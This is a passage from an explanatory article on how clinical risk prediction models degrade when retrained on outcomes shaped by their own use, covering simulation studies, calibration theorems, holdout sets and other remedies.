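If doctors instead treat everyone above a 20% risk and nobody below it, the prediction alternates between 50% and 10% forever. Liley and colleagues prove that when h is smooth and has a slope of −1 or steeper at the prediction it maps to itself, the predictions cannot settle unless they start exactly there. A strict cut-off is an extreme case of such a steep response.

These calculations assume that each version of the model fits the latest data perfectly and ignores all earlier data. Real models would follow the calculated pattern less closely, but the first error would be in the same direction. If treatment works and the model has no information about which patients received it because of a prediction, retraining will make the model underestimate patients' risk without treatment.

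### How much performance could a model lose?

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated retraining models on data that the models' own use had shaped. They used about 130,000 intensive-care records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV database and from five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury from demographic data and 12 hours of vital signs and laboratory results.

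The researchers imitated successful treatment by changing some recorded outcomes, a step they call label inversion. At the lowest nonzero setting, they changed the records of 5% of the patients the model had correctly flagged to show that they avoided the outcome. They also assumed that a low prediction could lead to neglect, so they changed the records of 1% of the patients the model had correctly left unflagged to show that they had the outcome. After each retraining, they reset the cut-off to give a sensitivity of 90%.

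In the first scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted death and retrained it after each of ten periods. When 5% of correct flags prevented a death, the first retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings. In the second scenario, a hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury and later built one that predicted death. Preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths, so the kidney injury model had changed the data used to train the death model.

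| Measure | Model never used | 5% of correct flags prevent the outcome | 50% prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, average specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New model after the kidney model, specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| New model after the kidney model, area under the precision-recall curve | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the journal version, specificity fell by a relative 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% in the second scenario. The 39% matches the loss after the first retraining in the preprint, which was unusually large. The average loss across all retrainings at the same setting was 20%.

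The assumption that some unflagged patients are neglected may explain much of the loss at the 5% setting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. It flags 90 of the patients who die and leaves 540 of the survivors unflagged. Preventing 5% of the flagged deaths removes four or five deaths, while neglecting 1% of the unflagged patients adds five or six. The added deaths occur in patients whose records suggested low risk. To keep sensitivity at 90%, the hospital may have to lower the cut-off to flag some of these patients, along with many survivors who resemble them. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining did harm even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

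They tried two remedies: adding an input that showed whether clinicians had acted on a prediction for the patient, and removing patients from the training data if clinicians had done so. In the first scenario, the remedies mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve but not specificity. In the second, they helped to varying degrees when few outcomes had changed and made no noticeable difference when many had.

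The extra input failed partly because the models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. This is plausible because in the simulation the input largely marked patients whom treatment had saved, and nobody has yet acted on a prediction for a new patient. Removing patients takes out people who were at high risk, which makes a rare outcome harder to learn. Neither remedy identifies patients harmed by neglect, which may be why specificity stayed low.

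### Several models in use at once

In a third scenario, the kidney and mortality models ran together without retraining. When a clinician acted on one model's prediction, the researchers assumed that the patient's condition had changed and that the other model's prediction was no longer valid. When clinicians acted on 75% of correct flags, 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions became invalid. "Effective accuracy" fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for the kidney model and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the mortality model.

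These losses follow almost directly from the definition, which never counts an invalid prediction as correct, even if it turns out to be right. The scenario is a good reason to rerun every model after a major change in treatment, as Vaid and colleagues recommend, but it does not show that a quarter of predictions would actually become wrong.

Models could also interfere with each other by changing which tests clinicians order, a possibility the simulation did not cover. SmartAlert reduced repeat blood counts by 15%, and many sepsis models use the white-cell count from the same test. A tool that discourages blood counts would probably leave a sepsis model with older or missing values, even if the sepsis model itself had not changed. Retraining the sepsis model might help for a while, but it could then learn to treat a missing count as a sign that another tool had predicted stability. If the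 hospital later switched that tool off, the sepsis model would have the same problem as Pike's retrained models, which did worse on complete records.

### Why lasting calibration can be a bad sign

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model calibrated both before and after launch is useless for treatment decisions. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, and 20% of them have the outcome. Clinicians then start to treat the group differently because of the prediction. If 20% still have the outcome, the change in treatment has made no difference to the group's outcome rate.

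More exactly, for every kind of patient x, one of two things must be true:

old treatment for x = new treatment for x, or P(outcome | treated, x) = P(outcome | untreated, x)

The proof assumes a yes-or-no treatment, a single yes-or-no patient feature, and a mix of patients that stays the same. It also assumes that clinicians treated either everyone or nobody before the model was launched, and afterwards treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

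Real models have many inputs, so different kinds of patients can get the same score. Treatment might help some of them and harm others while their overall outcome rate stays at 20%. A useful model could also appear calibrated if sicker patients began to arrive as treatment improved. Lasting calibration is therefore a reason to ask whether the model has changed anything, but it doesn't prove that the model has had no effect.

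The conclusion does not apply to a model that predicts a test result to help doctors decide whether to order the test. Here the "treatment" is the test itself, and skipping it does not change what the result would have been, so the second condition holds for every patient. The model can stay calibrated and still be useful, because it benefits patients by sparing them blood draws. Lasting calibration is therefore a good sign, but the hospital can check calibration only if it has results for some of the tests that doctors would have skipped.

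This exception applies only to the result at the time of the prediction. If skipping Monday's potassium test leaves a low level untreated, that may change Wednesday's result. The theorem is then relevant again, as it is for sepsis alerts that lead to antibiotics.

Good discrimination after launch can be even more misleading. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most. Suppose that equal numbers of patients have slow-growing and fast-growing tumours, and that six-month survival is 70% and 40% respectively when everyone is treated. Withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours lowers their survival to 20%, and the AUROC rises from 0.65 to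 0.75 because more of these patients die, as the model predicted.

A calibration check would reveal this harm at first, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new data, the retrained model would predict 20%, and the check would no longer reveal the harm.

### A hypothetical case from intensive care

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how retraining could make such a mistake permanent. In their hypothetical scenario, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%, so from 2020 to 2025 these patients do not get it, and they die.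 The retrained model then predicts 0% survival.

The fall to zero depends on nobody surviving without ECMO. If some patients did, the fall would be smaller, but the hospital would still have no recent data on how such patients do with ECMO, so it might not notice if better technology had raised their chances above 10%.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite loop, in which early fluids and hydrocortisone prevent the dangerously low blood pressure that a model predicted in patients with sepsis. Retraining would lower the model's predicted risk for the patients who most need early treatment.

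### Keeping some patients untouched by the model

The most direct remedy is a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom the hospital does not run the model. Clinicians treat these patients without the model's predictions, and the hospital retrains the model on the resulting data. Randomly withholding alerts is also a way to check a model, and a holdout set applies the same idea to training.

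Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how large the group should be. If N is the total number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) the cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

A larger holdout set leaves more patients without a score but makes the next model better for everyone else. The researchers weighed this trade-off for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout size was about 10,000, or 2.6%. This figure is only a rough guide because they had to use synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more training data.

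The ethical objection is that about 10,000 women would go without a score that helps doctors decide who needs aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set, the errors would affect everybody. Their argument is reasonable for the total number of cases, but a woman in the holdout group who develops pre-eclampsia gains nothing from a better score for later patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss whether such patients should give consent and what clinicians should tell them. They also consider clinical equipoise, the requirement that doctors be genuinely uncertain which group will do better. This requirement is hard to meet once a score has proved useful.

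Holdout sets also share the practical weaknesses of withheld alerts. If nobody orders a test, there is still no label, and doctors may apply what they have learned from the score to patients without a score. Assigning whole clinics to one group or the other would make the second problem less likely.

As with withheld alerts, the ethical objection is much weaker for a tool that discourages unnecessary blood tests, and a holdout set is probably the best choice there.

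### Recording or modelling what clinicians do

Hospitals could instead record which predictions led to action. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend this because most other remedies depend on these records. But they note that hospitals would have to stop using their models until the tracking was in place. Without accurate records, developers might have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction from later training data.

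Even good records may not be enough, because a doctor who gives antibiotics after an alert might have given them anyway, and a log cannot record what would have happened without the alert. The hospital also cannot solve this by retraining only on patients who had a score but no treatment. Doctors often leave patients untreated because they look well, so the model would again learn from a selected group.

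A more ambitious approach is to include treatment in the model. The model then estimates a patient's risk under a stated plan, such as no extra treatment, rather than predicting what usually happens. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. It works best with data from large randomised trials, but such data seldom exist. With ordinary records, it has the same limits as weighting. The data may omit an important reason for treatment, and if doctors always follow a treatment rule, there may be no untreated patients to compare with treated ones.

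The problem is harder when patients have repeated tests and treatments. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes a closed loop in which the disease affects testing and treatment, and treatment then affects the course of the disease. A model of that loop has to account for why clinicians took each measurement and gave each treatment.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) offers a way to evaluate a changing model without withholding it from anyone. It compares patients just above and just below the risk threshold for an intervention, who should otherwise be similar. This comparison can show whether the intervention helps patients near the threshold, but it does not provide clean training data for patients at much higher or lower risk.

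### Leaving the model alone

A hospital can avoid retraining its model on contaminated data by never retraining it, but Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that a fixed model will lose accuracy as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Recalibrating the model does not avoid the contamination, because it uses the same affected outcomes.

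Some models last for years, though. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no clear trend for the first two and a half years. It may have fallen in the final year, but that could mean either that the model had become less accurate or that care had improved.

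The same study shows why a hospital should find the cause of a model's decline before retraining it. Vanderbilt also used a model to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, there was one true case for about every 19 patients flagged. In February 2021, the figure jumped to one in 136 because the hospital had started running the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original patients it was one in 22, so the jump gave no reason to retrain the model for them.
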